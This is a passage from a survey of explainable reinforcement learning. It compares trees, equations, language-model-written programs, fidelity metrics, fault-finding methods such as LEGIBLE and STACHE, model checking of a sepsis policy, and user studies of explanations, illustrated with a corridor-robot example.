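- **The manufacturing task from Topin and Veloso's work on graphs, with seven items:** the trees earned between −4.08 and −4.00, where −4 is the best possible. They were about four levels deep, compared with about six for VIPER's.
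- **A road with potholes in two of its three lanes:** the trees earned between 45.4 and 49.2 out of about 50, depending on the training algorithm, and VIPER's earned 46.3.

The reward of 45.4 came from trees with about one test on average. The lane without potholes gives 10% less reward, so an agent that always stayed in it would score about the same.

That policy is sensible for a very small tree. When Topin and colleagues limited tree depth, their trees used the safe lane wherever they had too few tests to describe the potholes. VIPER's trees, which were trained to copy an expert that steered around the potholes, earned less reward. Direct training can therefore find a strategy that suits a small tree, whereas distillation has to compress whatever the network learned. However, Marton and colleagues say that adding the questions makes the learning problem harder than the original task, which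 limits the method to very simple tasks.

### Training hard trees directly

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains a hard decision tree with PPO. The agent always acts by comparing one feature with one threshold at each split. The researchers treat the splits as soft only when calculating gradients, a technique called a straight-through operator. The tree is not converted afterward, so people read the same tree that was trained.

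Training is unstable because a change near the top of a tree can redirect every state below it. Marton and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times as much as at the start. They also use a neural network to estimate values during training, but the trained agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

The table gives average rewards over 25 test runs and average tree sizes, counting both decision nodes and leaves. The distilled trees copy the neural network and have up to eight levels.

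| Task | Neural network | SYMPOL | SYMPOL nodes | Distilled tree | Distilled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 39 | 476 | 315 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | 79 | −75 | 173 |
| Mountain Car | 95 | 94 | 23 | 96 | 312 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | 56 | −854 | 388 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | 55 | −150 | 270 |

SYMPOL's trees match the network on cart-pole and Mountain Car with a small fraction of the nodes in the distilled trees. They score well below the network on Pendulum and fail on Lunar Lander. The Lunar Lander row also gives reason to doubt Silva and colleagues' comparison, because their network scored only 88 on that task, which was easy for a soft tree to match.

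The maximum reward in the five grid tasks is about 1. SYMPOL came within 0.012 of the network in four of them and beat it in the fifth, where the agent has to pass through a gap in a lava barrier (0.953 against 0.760). Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit such tasks because the features are categories, such as "wall" or "lava", instead of physical quantities.

Reading one of these trees exposed a flaw that its score did not. SYMPOL scored 0.939 in a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to keep an empty square on its left and avoid stepping into lava, with no test for where the goal was. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. Ordinary networks failed in the same way, but a reader could not have foreseen this from their weights. The researchers then trained a new tree with random positions,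 and it learned to recognise the goal.

Silva and colleagues' wildfire tree has a similar shortcut. It never sends a drone south or east, which works because the simulated fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west.

Other researchers also train hard trees directly. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves a tree step by step with methods from ordinary tree fitting and reports results competitive with VIPER's. One of the tree methods outperformed the neural ones in four of its 17 environments. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) trains hard trees whose tests can combine several features. It describes these trees as more accurate than single-feature trees, but their combined tests, like INTERPRETER's, are harder to read.

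### Equations and searched programs

A policy can also be an equation. For the corridor robot, let k be 1 if it has the key, p be 1 if it is at position 4 and r be 1 if the light is red, with each being 0 otherwise. Then

direction = (2k − 1)(1 − k × p × r)

gives −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for waiting. This one line reproduces all 60 rows of the policy, including the fault, though a reader has to work through the algebra to notice it.

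Equations, like programs, suit continuous actions, but a small edit to an equation can change the policy's behaviour completely. Saulières lists only four works that train a policy directly as an equation, including Landajuela et al. (2021), and three that train it as a program.

One of those three, by Trivedi and colleagues (2021), searches a learned program space, in which a neural network represents each program as a list of numbers. The search can change the numbers slightly and turn the result back into code, instead of editing the code directly.

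### Programs written by language models

Large language models have made this search much easier. They can write code, so they can propose a whole policy and revise it based on how it performs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an earlier method, which used a language model to guide a search through programs in a special-purpose language, had difficulty keeping to that language. Two studies from 2026 allow ordinary code instead.

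*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) gives a language model a description of the states, actions and reward, but not of the transitions. The model writes ten Python policies. The researchers run them all and return the best one, with its results, to the model, which comments on it and writes new versions.

These programs matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of 19 tasks, usually with far less experience. Two of the 15 are grid tasks that neither the programs nor the standard algorithms solved. The programs lost only in four of the six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the policy sets the torque on each joint. They did well with a robot arm when the policy only had to choose how far to move the hand.

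The language model also starts with knowledge that the other algorithms lack. It reproduced the publicly documented map of a standard maze without internet access, so the researchers built a new maze. It also did as well as the standard algorithms on random grids whose types of square had no labels, which suggests that it wasn't relying only on remembered tasks.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) go further in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* by giving a coding agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, the environment's source code. The agent can look up the rules while writing the policy, but the finished program receives only the observations that a trained network would. The agent's programs outperformed a standard model-free algorithm in 15 of 16 tasks. In a grid task with a locked door, the agent needed 1,789 steps of experience to reach 80% success, while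 DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, needed 400,000.

Some of the other baselines were weak. The standard DQN never reached 80% in three of the four grid tasks, although Marton and colleagues' network solved a version of the locked-door task within a million steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested policies built only from fixed recordings. The table gives average scores.

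| Tasks | Best baseline | Written program |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Simulated running and walking | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Controlling a robotic hand | 34.8 | 17.4 |

Some of the programs are easy to check. In one for StarCraft battles, a ranged unit retreats when the nearest enemy close-combat unit comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after it has attacked. A reader can use this rule to predict the unit's behaviour, or test whether 2.8 is a sensible distance.

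Code isn't always readable in this sense, though. For one of the running tasks, the coding agent wrote a program that fits a statistical model, kernel ridge regression, to 10,000 recorded steps. Even if the code is clear, the actions depend on numbers the model derives from the recordings, and a reader can't follow those numbers any more than a network's weights. In Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's grids, the programs run a planning algorithm before every move. A reader learns what the agent is trying to do and how it decides, but has to carry out the planning to predict its next step.

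### Where the cost is small and where it is large

A readable policy loses little performance when a few comparisons are enough to choose the right action. In cart-pole, Mountain Car and most of the grid tasks, trees of a few dozen nodes do about as well as networks. Small trees lose a lot of performance on Lunar Lander, where the agent has to control its height, speed and angle together.

But this loss seems to come from the tree's form rather than from readability in general. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, Zhang and colleagues' programs reached a return of 211 in all three attempts, close to the 241 reached by Marton and colleagues' network. A program can combine height and speed in one formula, while a tree of single-feature tests has to approximate that formula in steps. Setting several joint torques at once is still difficult for both trees and programs.

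In all these studies, people or the simulator supplied the readable inputs. Cart-pole provides the cart's position and velocity, and the grids provide labelled squares. For wildfire tracking, Silva and colleagues gave each drone six values, including its distances to the fires, and for StarCraft they replaced the screen with 37 values. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill also told the language model what each measurement meant. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise says that earlier tree methods needed hand-made features or structured inputs.

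The neural baselines in these comparisons generally received the same inputs, so the difference in scores shows how much performance is lost by making the decisions readable when the inputs are already readable. An agent that has only a camera would also have to turn pixels into named features, and any mistakes in that step would lower its score further.

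## How can one tell whether an explanation matches the policy?

An explanation can match a policy's actions, its returns or its whole runs, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Let π be the original policy and π̂ the policy that someone would follow if they took the explanation literally. The simplest measure is

agreement over all states = states where π̂(s) = π(s) ÷ all states

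This counts a state that never occurs as much as one that occurs constantly. The alternative is to weight each state by d(s), the share of its steps that the agent spends there:

agreement over visited states = Σ d(s) × match(s)

where match(s) is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Two other measures compare the consequences of the actions:

difference in return = J(π̂) − J(π)

trajectory match = runs where π̂ and π go through the same states ÷ all runs

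J is the average return, and both policies start each run in the same state. If the environment is random, even the same policy produces different runs, so researchers have to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single runs.

### The four measures in the corridor

Suppose the five colours of light are equally likely, every run starts at position 3 without the key, and we stop any run after 100 steps. The table compares two explanations of the corridor robot. The first is the rule "left without the key, right with it". The second adds an exception with the wrong colour, in which the robot waits at position 4 with the key when the light is green, although it actually waits there when the light is red.

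| Measure | Rule without an exception | Rule with an exception for green |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all 60 states | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Agreement over the steps of the robot's runs | 31% | 30% |
| Agreement over the steps of the explanation's own runs | 98% | 30% |
| Average return (the robot's is 0.34) | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Runs predicted correctly | 80% | 60% |

The first rule is correct in 59 of the 60 states, including all 48 without a red light. But it predicts that the door will open in every run, and the robot fails in 20% of them. The one wrong state causes this error because every run with a red light passes through it. If we tested the rule only on runs without a red light, it would get a perfect score on all four measures.

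The rule's agreement over the robot's own steps is low because the robot waits for 94 of the 100 steps in a red run. If we stopped runs after 20 steps, agreement would be 75%. This measure can therefore depend heavily on when researchers end a run.

The second explanation gets the same average return as the robot, because each fails under one colour in five. But it is wrong about what happens under red and under green.

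### Higher agreement, lower return

The measures also come apart in real tests. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, recorded 1,000 runs of each trained agent and distilled the agent into several simple models. One was a decision tree. Another was logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum. For a DQN agent on Lunar Lander, they report:

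| Surrogate | Agreement with the agent | Share of the agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues treated return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate is meant to replace the agent, but a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is a poor explanation of it. The percentages may also exaggerate the gap, because this agent was one of the weaker ones on the task and the same difference is a larger percentage of a small return.

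An agreement score should also be compared with a baseline. In two Atari games, one of the agents took the same action at every step, so matching it was trivial. Qian and colleagues rightly say that these results are uninformative. In the corridor, the rule "always go right" would match the agent's action on six of the nine steps (67%) in a run without a red light, even though it misses the errand entirely.

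### Situations that the test runs missed

If a fault appears in a fraction q of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. If one run in five has a red light, there is an 11% chance that ten runs will include no red light. If only one run in 100 has one, the chance is 37% for 100 runs, and it takes about 300 runs to bring it below 5%.

This calculation only holds if the agent later meets the same mix of situations. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) reports that decision-tree surrogates stayed accurate on new runs that began after delays of up to 29 steps. This is a fairly mild check, because changing the delay produces a new run but mostly familiar situations.

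*Faithful to What?* (2025) shows that a larger change can have a much greater effect. A linear surrogate for a neural network trained on California housing data matched the network about as well as usual for the 10% of homes with the highest incomes. For the 10% with the lowest incomes, the surrogate's fidelity score fell to 0.289 because the network's behaviour there was far from linear.

A surrogate that controls the task also creates new situations through its own mistakes. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), a study of surrogates for language-model agents, therefore requires more than accuracy on held-out data to show that a surrogate can replace an agent. The last of its four tests is whether the surrogate predicts new runs by a group of agents when the surrogate took no part in those runs.

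### Testing graphs, surrogates and clips

Researchers can test a graph by comparing its predictions with new runs. They need to check its timing as well as its actions, as the two-node corridor graph showed. *xSRL* (2024) scores its graphs on how well they predict the agent's action. For agents that switch between a task policy and a safety policy, it also scores how well the graphs identify the policy in control. For one agent, the action score fell to 42.8% when an adversary interfered. The best score for identifying the policy was 94.7%, but that agent used its task policy for most actions, so a graph that always predicted the task policy would also have scored well.

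A rule set, tree or program used as a surrogate can perform the task itself, so researchers can calculate all four measures for it. For some trees, they can also check every state at once, as Bastani and colleagues did with VIPER. Written summaries are harder to test because a language model can add claims that the recordings don't support.

Clips would get a perfect score for agreement no matter how misleading the selection was. For example, if five runs of the corridor robot were chosen at random, there would be a 33% chance that none of them included a red light.

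A useful test should therefore measure what a viewer would conclude from the clips. Lage and colleagues measured both the accuracy of their simulated learners and the difference in value between the reconstructed policy and the original. In the HIV task, a simulated imitator given one set of examples predicted actions poorly but still reconstructed a policy of similar value. A viewer who learned the same thing from those examples would know roughly how well the treatment works, but not which drugs the agent will give.

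Some explanations only mark certain features or states as critical. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test for these:

fidelity = return before the change − return after the change

The change removes or alters whatever the explanation marks as critical, and a larger drop in return counts as higher fidelity. This can penalise a correct explanation of a fault. If an explanation marks position 4 under a red light as critical and we replace the robot's action there with random ones, the robot will eventually get past and open the door. The return then rises instead of falling, so the explanation gets a negative score.

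In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) try to make clips less misleading by searching for start states that lead to unusual behaviour. Their algorithm runs the policy from a set of random start states, keeps the states that add most to the collection, and alters and recombines them to get new start states. A run scores highly if it differs from the others in its route, the share of positions it visits or its certainty (the average probability the policy gave to the actions it took).

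From position 3, the corridor robot visits all six positions under most colours but only four under red, so the first red run would stand out. But Altmann and colleagues define the method only for changes to the agent's starting position. Someone would have to suspect that the light might matter and let the search change it too. In grid tasks, the selected runs represented the policy significantly better than random ones. In continuous control, the method was most useful for policies early in training.

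### Using mined rules to find weak spots

Rules taken from a policy can also help researchers find situations where it behaves inconsistently. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, present a method called LEGIBLE, which works as follows:

1. Record 600 runs and extract rules about which actions the agent takes or avoids under certain conditions. Keep the rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time.
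2. Extend each rule to similar situations, using symmetries that a person has written down. In Pac-Man, for example, a rule about going north also gives rules for east, south and west.
3. Run the agent again and make it follow the extended rules. If its return rises significantly (p < 0.05), it had failed to apply in some situations what it did correctly in others.

One rule for Pac-Man was to avoid going north if there is a wall and no food in that direction. Enforcing the same rule in all four directions raised the agent's return, so the agent had not fully learned to avoid walls.

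For the corridor robot, step 1 might produce the rule "at position 4 with the key and a green light, go right". If a person had specified that the light's colour shouldn't matter, step 2 would extend the rule to red lights. Enforcing the extended rule would raise the average return from 0.34 to 0.43 and expose the fault. The recordings in step 1 wouldn't need to include a red light, but the runs in step 3 would.

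Tappler and colleagues tested agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, using 21 to 122 sets of extended rules per agent on average. Depending on the task, 5% to 16% of these sets revealed a weakness. The paper's text gives a maximum of 24%, but in its results that figure is for a baseline that used random rules. The random rules found more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in three driving tasks and fewer in the other eight. Up to 5% of useless rule sets could pass the significance test by chance, so the lowest result is weak evidence.

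The combined rules give stronger evidence that many of the weaknesses were real. In the full-sized Pac-Man level with capsules, they raised the average return from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the agent for twice as long gave 1,552. The average return also rose in every other task, though only slightly in one.

LEGIBLE worked with up to 117 features, but it needs discrete actions and divides each numerical feature into intervals. Its rules apply across many states, so they are a global explanation, but they cover only part of the policy. A fault that breaks none of the specified symmetries can go unnoticed.

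### Searching outward from one decision

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid sampling by querying the policy in every state around a chosen one. This is a local explanation because it concerns a single decision. It is also exact, since it uses the original policy instead of a surrogate. They measure how far apart two states are as

distance = sum of the differences in numerical features + number of other features that differ

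The search changes one feature at a time, moving numeric features by one step, and checks which action the policy would take. It continues outward from states with the same action and stops at states with a different one. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region, and the nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals.

Suppose we ask why the corridor robot goes right at position 4 with the key and a green light. The robustness region contains 29 states, all those with the key except the one where the robot waits. The two minimal counterfactuals are that the robot would go left without the key and would wait under a red light. The search can query states that haven't occurred, so it finds the fault even if nobody has recorded a run with a red light.

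In this example, the search queries the policy in 59 of the 60 states, almost as many as writing out the whole policy would require. For larger tasks, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. If we started it at position 1 with the key and a green light, it would stop after finding that the robot goes left without the key. It would miss the fault, which is four changes away.

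The exact version was tested on a standard taxi task with 500 states, 404 of them reachable. For one of the trained agent's decisions to pick up a passenger, the region contained three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. For a decision to drive south, it contained 125, a quarter of the total. In the state where the trained agent drove south, a half-trained agent drove the wrong way, and its region contained only one state.

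Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training makes the regions smaller for actions that need precision and larger for general navigation. Their detailed evidence comes from one state of each kind, so the pattern is plausible but not established. In a 6 by 6 grid, they also found a forward move whose region had only two states, which they took as a sign of brittleness. But a small region isn't necessarily a fault, as the taxi's pickup shows.

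The method requires a deterministic policy and discrete features, and it needs more computation as the region grows. A person also has to choose the features, and this choice determines which states count as neighbours.

### Checking every possible run

Model checking can give exact results for a whole policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, queries the policy for its action and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The resulting Markov chain covers every possible run, and a program called Storm uses it to calculate the exact probability of an event.

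For the corridor robot, this would give an 80% chance that the door opens. Doing the same for the rule "left without the key, right with it" would give 100%, which would reveal the mismatch without any recorded runs. But the model of the corridor would have to include the red light.

The sepsis model is a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. Its 717 states consist of 716 groups of similar patient conditions and one starting state. Its 25 actions combine five levels of intravenous fluids with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Under the trained policy, all 717 states were still reachable, but the number of possible transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

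| Event | Policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patient survives | best possible | 87.5% |
| Patient survives | worst possible | 63.3% |
| Patient survives | trained | 87.5% |
| Patient survives without ever receiving either treatment | trained | 21.6% |
| Patient at some point receives maximum fluids and no vasopressors | trained | 54.1% |
| Patient at some point receives the maximum of both | trained | 10.3% |

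The trained policy did as well as the best possible one partly because Gross first trained it to copy an optimal policy and then, during further training, replaced any suboptimal action it chose. The probabilities are global results because they cover everything the policy can do in the model.

Gross also looked at which of the 47 patient features the policy relied on. Gross ranked the features globally by removing each one in turn and recalculating survival, and locally for each state by shuffling each feature's values. The fluid dose from the previous four hours came first in the global ranking and in 93.4% of the local ones. Gross suggests that the policy may mostly continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which its perfect survival score would not reveal.

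This interpretation is less certain than the probabilities. Each condition in the model is a fixed list of 47 numbers, so the network could be using the last dose to identify the current condition. The dose would then be important even if the policy had learned a suitable treatment for each condition.

COOL-MC needs a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states and discrete actions, and it can't handle a policy with memory unless the state includes the relevant history. Writing all 47 features into even this model produced files of several gigabytes that used up the available memory, so Gross numbered the conditions and looked up their features separately. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and the benchmark is not meant to guide treatment.

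Exact agreement within a model also says little about what happens outside it. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks on the decisions of one optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. COOL-MC showed that 82 of them behaved identically in every state they could reach and always finished the jobs. The researchers then gave five of these networks more jobs:

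| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the probabilities of completing all the jobs. An explanation that perfectly matched one of these networks on five jobs would match the other four equally well, but it couldn't correctly predict the success of all five networks on seven jobs.

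## What do people learn from each kind of explanation?

User studies measure at least six things, and an explanation can do well on some while failing on others. Suppose someone reads the rule "left without the key, right with it" for the corridor robot, and the light is red in one run out of five.

| Measure | Typical question | Answer from someone who has read the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Was the explanation clear? | Yes, it's short and makes sense |
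| Confidence | How sure are you of your answers? | Very sure |
| Trust | Would you leave the robot to work alone? | Yes, although it fails in a fifth of its runs |
| Predicting actions | What will the robot do in this state? | Correct in 59 of 60 states |
| Identifying or ranking agents | Is this robot better than a twin without the fault? | No, they seem the same |
| Spotting failures | When does the robot fail? | Never |

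Liking, confidence and trust can all rise without any improvement in the other three because they depend on how the explanation seems to the reader, who doesn't have to check it against the policy. Milani and colleagues give the example of methods that learn from human-written explanations of an agent's actions. These methods can produce plausible text unrelated to how the agent decides, so any trust the text creates is unfounded.

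Ratings are also hard to compare between studies. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which tested several kinds of explanation on 286 people, notes that researchers had no validated questionnaire for asking untrained users how explainable an agent is.

People should trust a good agent more than a bad one, so more trust isn't always better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies agents that change their policy after feedback from users, who tend to assume that their feedback has improved the agent. It compares four ways of presenting an update, including clips showing the old and new policies side by side in the same situation, in random situations or in situations with a salient contrast between them. The salient contrasts helped people judge the update more accurately, made them less likely to assume that it was an improvement, and brought their trust closer to what the agent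 deserved.

The more objective measures also test different kinds of knowledge. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier studies asked people to predict the agent's next action. But someone could correctly predict that the corridor robot will go left when it doesn't have the key, while believing that it simply likes the left end. *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) suggests testing whether an explanation helps people find faults in an agent or work with it as a team, with ratings as a useful addition.

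### Video summaries compared with collected data

In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations*, Pierson compared video summaries of agents with explanations built from data about the same agents' play. She trained eight agents to play Ms. Pac-Man and modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to record a broad range of this data as well as select clips.

The user study had 232 participants, who each answered questions about two agents from a set of four. Some saw the video summary, some the data-based explanation and some a combination of the two. The questions covered four subjects:

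- the agent's next moves
- the parts of the maze that mattered to it
- the risks it faced
- its overall capabilities

The explanations built from the data led to more correct answers about the agents and their strategies. But no format was best in every context. People's trust in their assessment of an agent did not directly correlate with how well they did, so Pierson recommends measuring trust and effectiveness separately.

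One possible reason for the result is that data can cover many runs, while a summary shows only a few moments. In the corridor, five clips of the robot opening the door can't show how often it fails. A chart of where the robot spends its time would show a large peak at position 4 if the recordings included red lights, but it wouldn't explain why.

The questions may also have closely matched the data shown in the explanation. For example, if an explanation shows where an agent usually loses its lives, people can almost read off the risks it faces. Reward charts had a similar advantage in the study by Septon and colleagues. A fair comparison between formats therefore needs questions that no format answers directly.

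### Working out what an agent is trying to do

Towers and colleagues asked people to identify an agent's goal, which none of their explanations stated. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards:

- **Dots:** 1 point for each dot eaten.
- **Pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill and each ghost eaten.
- **Survival:** 0.5 points for every step it stays alive.
- **Losing a life:** −0.5 points for every step it stays alive, which makes it best to die quickly.

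The participants were 100 people recruited online from North America and the UK. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, chose one of the four goals and said how confident they were. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation during training, a text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, a saliency map, and a sentence naming its next action.

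The table shows results from 400 answers for each explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped people understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct among confident answers | Rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
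| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video worked clearly better than guessing for all four goals. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right. Nine did so with the expected rewards, eight with the next action and five with the saliency map. If everyone had guessed, we would expect about five to do so.

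People who saw the expected rewards did better than guessing, mainly because of one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign, and they identified it 50.5% of the time. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%.

Naming the next action also worked for only one goal, survival, which people identified 46.5% of the time. But they chose survival for 144 of the 400 questions, although it was the right answer for only 100. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die. Such a bias makes faults harder to find, because a faulty agent may be doing something that no sensible player would want to do.

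Saliency maps misled people. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map only works if the network relies on the same features that people consider important for a given goal. A bright ghost could mean that the agent wants to eat it, avoid it or be caught by it.

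Participants' ratings did not match how well the explanations worked. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although the sentence barely helped them. The expected rewards received the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, but came second in accuracy. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. These figures exclude five very unconfident answers, four of which were correct.

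Some of the low scores may be due to the survey. Several participants said they were confused by the task or the explanations. Others may have rushed, since the survey had no attention checks after the comprehension questions, and people who spent longer on those questions tended to get more of them right (a correlation of 0.325). With 100 participants, a correlation of this size would rarely occur by chance, although Towers and colleagues dismiss it as weak.

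All four explanations were also about a single moment in the game, so the study tested whether local explanations can convey a global fact. The video most resembles the demonstrations in a policy summary. Its success suggests that people can infer a goal more easily from a stretch of behaviour than from the reasons for one action. Even so, participants confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They identified the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69% of the time, but the agent that ate dots only about 41% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

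### Can people follow trees and rule lists?

Silva and colleagues tested whether people could use a readable policy to make decisions themselves. They compared a decision tree, a neural network and a rule list, which is a tree where each "yes" ends in an action and each "no" leads to the next question. Participants found the tree and the rule list more helpful than the network, and were objectively more efficient with them (p < 0.001 for both).

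This confirms that people can follow such policies, but a neural network is easy to beat in this comparison because working out its action by hand takes a long series of multiplications and additions. The study doesn't show whether people learn more about an agent from a tree than from clips or a graph.

People can also follow a tree without understanding the agent's strategy. Someone with the corridor robot's tree could check for the key, then for position 4, then for a red light, and correctly predict that the robot will wait. They would need to think a step further to see that waiting leads back to the same state, so the robot will never open the door. A test of next-action predictions alone wouldn't show whether anyone had noticed this fault in the tree.

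As with VIPER's trees, people can trace one decision quickly even in a large tree, but reading the whole policy takes longer as the tree grows. A study that asks people to trace single decisions could therefore find large trees nearly as usable as small ones, even if nobody could describe the strategy of a large one.

Most direct evidence on how a model's size affects its interpretability comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lavrač (1999) in which people's views of how interpretable a model was depended on its size, even among models of the same kind. It also cites several user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. But those studies were about classifiers, which make one decision at a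 time.

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer could make instead. They started from simulatability, which is how well a person can work out the agent's actions from the policy. Zachary Lipton distinguishes two versions of it: how hard it is to calculate the action for one state, and how hard it is to read the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues measure the first by the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the second by the size of the policy in bytes.

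The two can differ a lot. In the corridor, the reader can find any action with one lookup in the full table, but the table has 60 rows. The equation from the section on training readable policies fits on one line but requires some algebra for every state.

Policies must be in the same form to be compared fairly. A neural network normally runs on fast software that handles many numbers at once, while a tree may run one step at a time. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into a plain Python program that writes out each operation in order. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores even if some were much larger than others.

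They used the method on about 40,000 policies, far more than people could ever read. They took trained networks for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games, and distilled them into four kinds of policy:

- decision trees
- oblique trees, whose tests combine several features
- linear policies, which calculate a weighted sum for each action
- neural networks with two small layers

The trees had 4 to 128 nodes, and the networks had 2 to 16 units per layer. For Atari, the policies received lists of objects instead of pixels.

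Kohler and colleagues found trees more readable than networks when they measured readability by time per action. When they measured it by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The two measures can disagree because a tree uses only one of its branches for each decision, while a network uses nearly all its weights.

Kohler and colleagues take these results as support for their method because the first agrees with the user studies and the second agrees with Lipton's argument that a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. This support is fairly weak because the two measures give opposite rankings, so one of them was likely to agree with the user studies whatever those studies found. Lipton also offers no test on people for his argument.

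The method is more convincing for comparing policies on the same task. No one kind of policy did best on every task by either measure. A small network best balanced readability and reward on Lunar Lander, while a tree did so on Pong. On Lunar Lander, the policy could be made more readable, up to a point, without losing reward. None of the simplified policies solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of a policy's readability on both measures, though it mattered much more for time than for size.

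A short program can still be hard to understand. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for Mountain Car, where x is the car's position and v its velocity:

left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest value. The policy has only nine numbers, so it would score well on both measures, but few readers could tell from them what the car does. At x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the car pushes left if it is already moving left faster than about 0.009, coasts if it is moving right faster than about 0.067, and pushes right otherwise. So it mostly pushes in the direction it is already moving. Neither measure includes the work of deriving this description from the numbers.

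The measures also don't reflect whether the features mean anything to the reader. If we renamed "has the key" and "the light is red" as x₁₇ and x₂₃, the robot's program would be about the same size and speed but much harder to understand. The measures don't account for fidelity either. The two-line rule for the corridor robot is shorter and faster than the four-line policy, so it would score better even though it leaves out the fault.

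Another difficulty that Kohler and colleagues point out is that a person following an agent has to reread its policy at every step. They therefore also added up the time over whole runs and found the same trade-offs between readability and reward. But in some tasks the length of a run depends on the policy, so the total time can reflect the agent's performance as well as the policy's readability.

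These measures therefore help rule out policies that are too large to read and help choose a few candidates to test on people, but they can't show that anyone would understand those candidates.

### How the families compare

Few researchers test their explanations on people. Towers and colleagues report that Milani's team found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers (22%) on explainable reinforcement learning, and that these studies varied widely in approach. Demonstrations seem to have the most user tests, probably because a computer can measure the fidelity of a tree or graph, but researchers have to ask people to find out what a clip conveys.

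The table summarizes the main trade-offs. Readers can't use its last column to rank the families, because the studies used different agents and questions and tested different kinds of explanation. For example, Towers and colleagues tested no graphs or rule sets, and Silva and colleagues tested no clips.

| Kind of explanation | What it reveals | What it hides | What it needs | Who can use it | How well researchers have tested it on people |
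|---|---|---|---|---|---|
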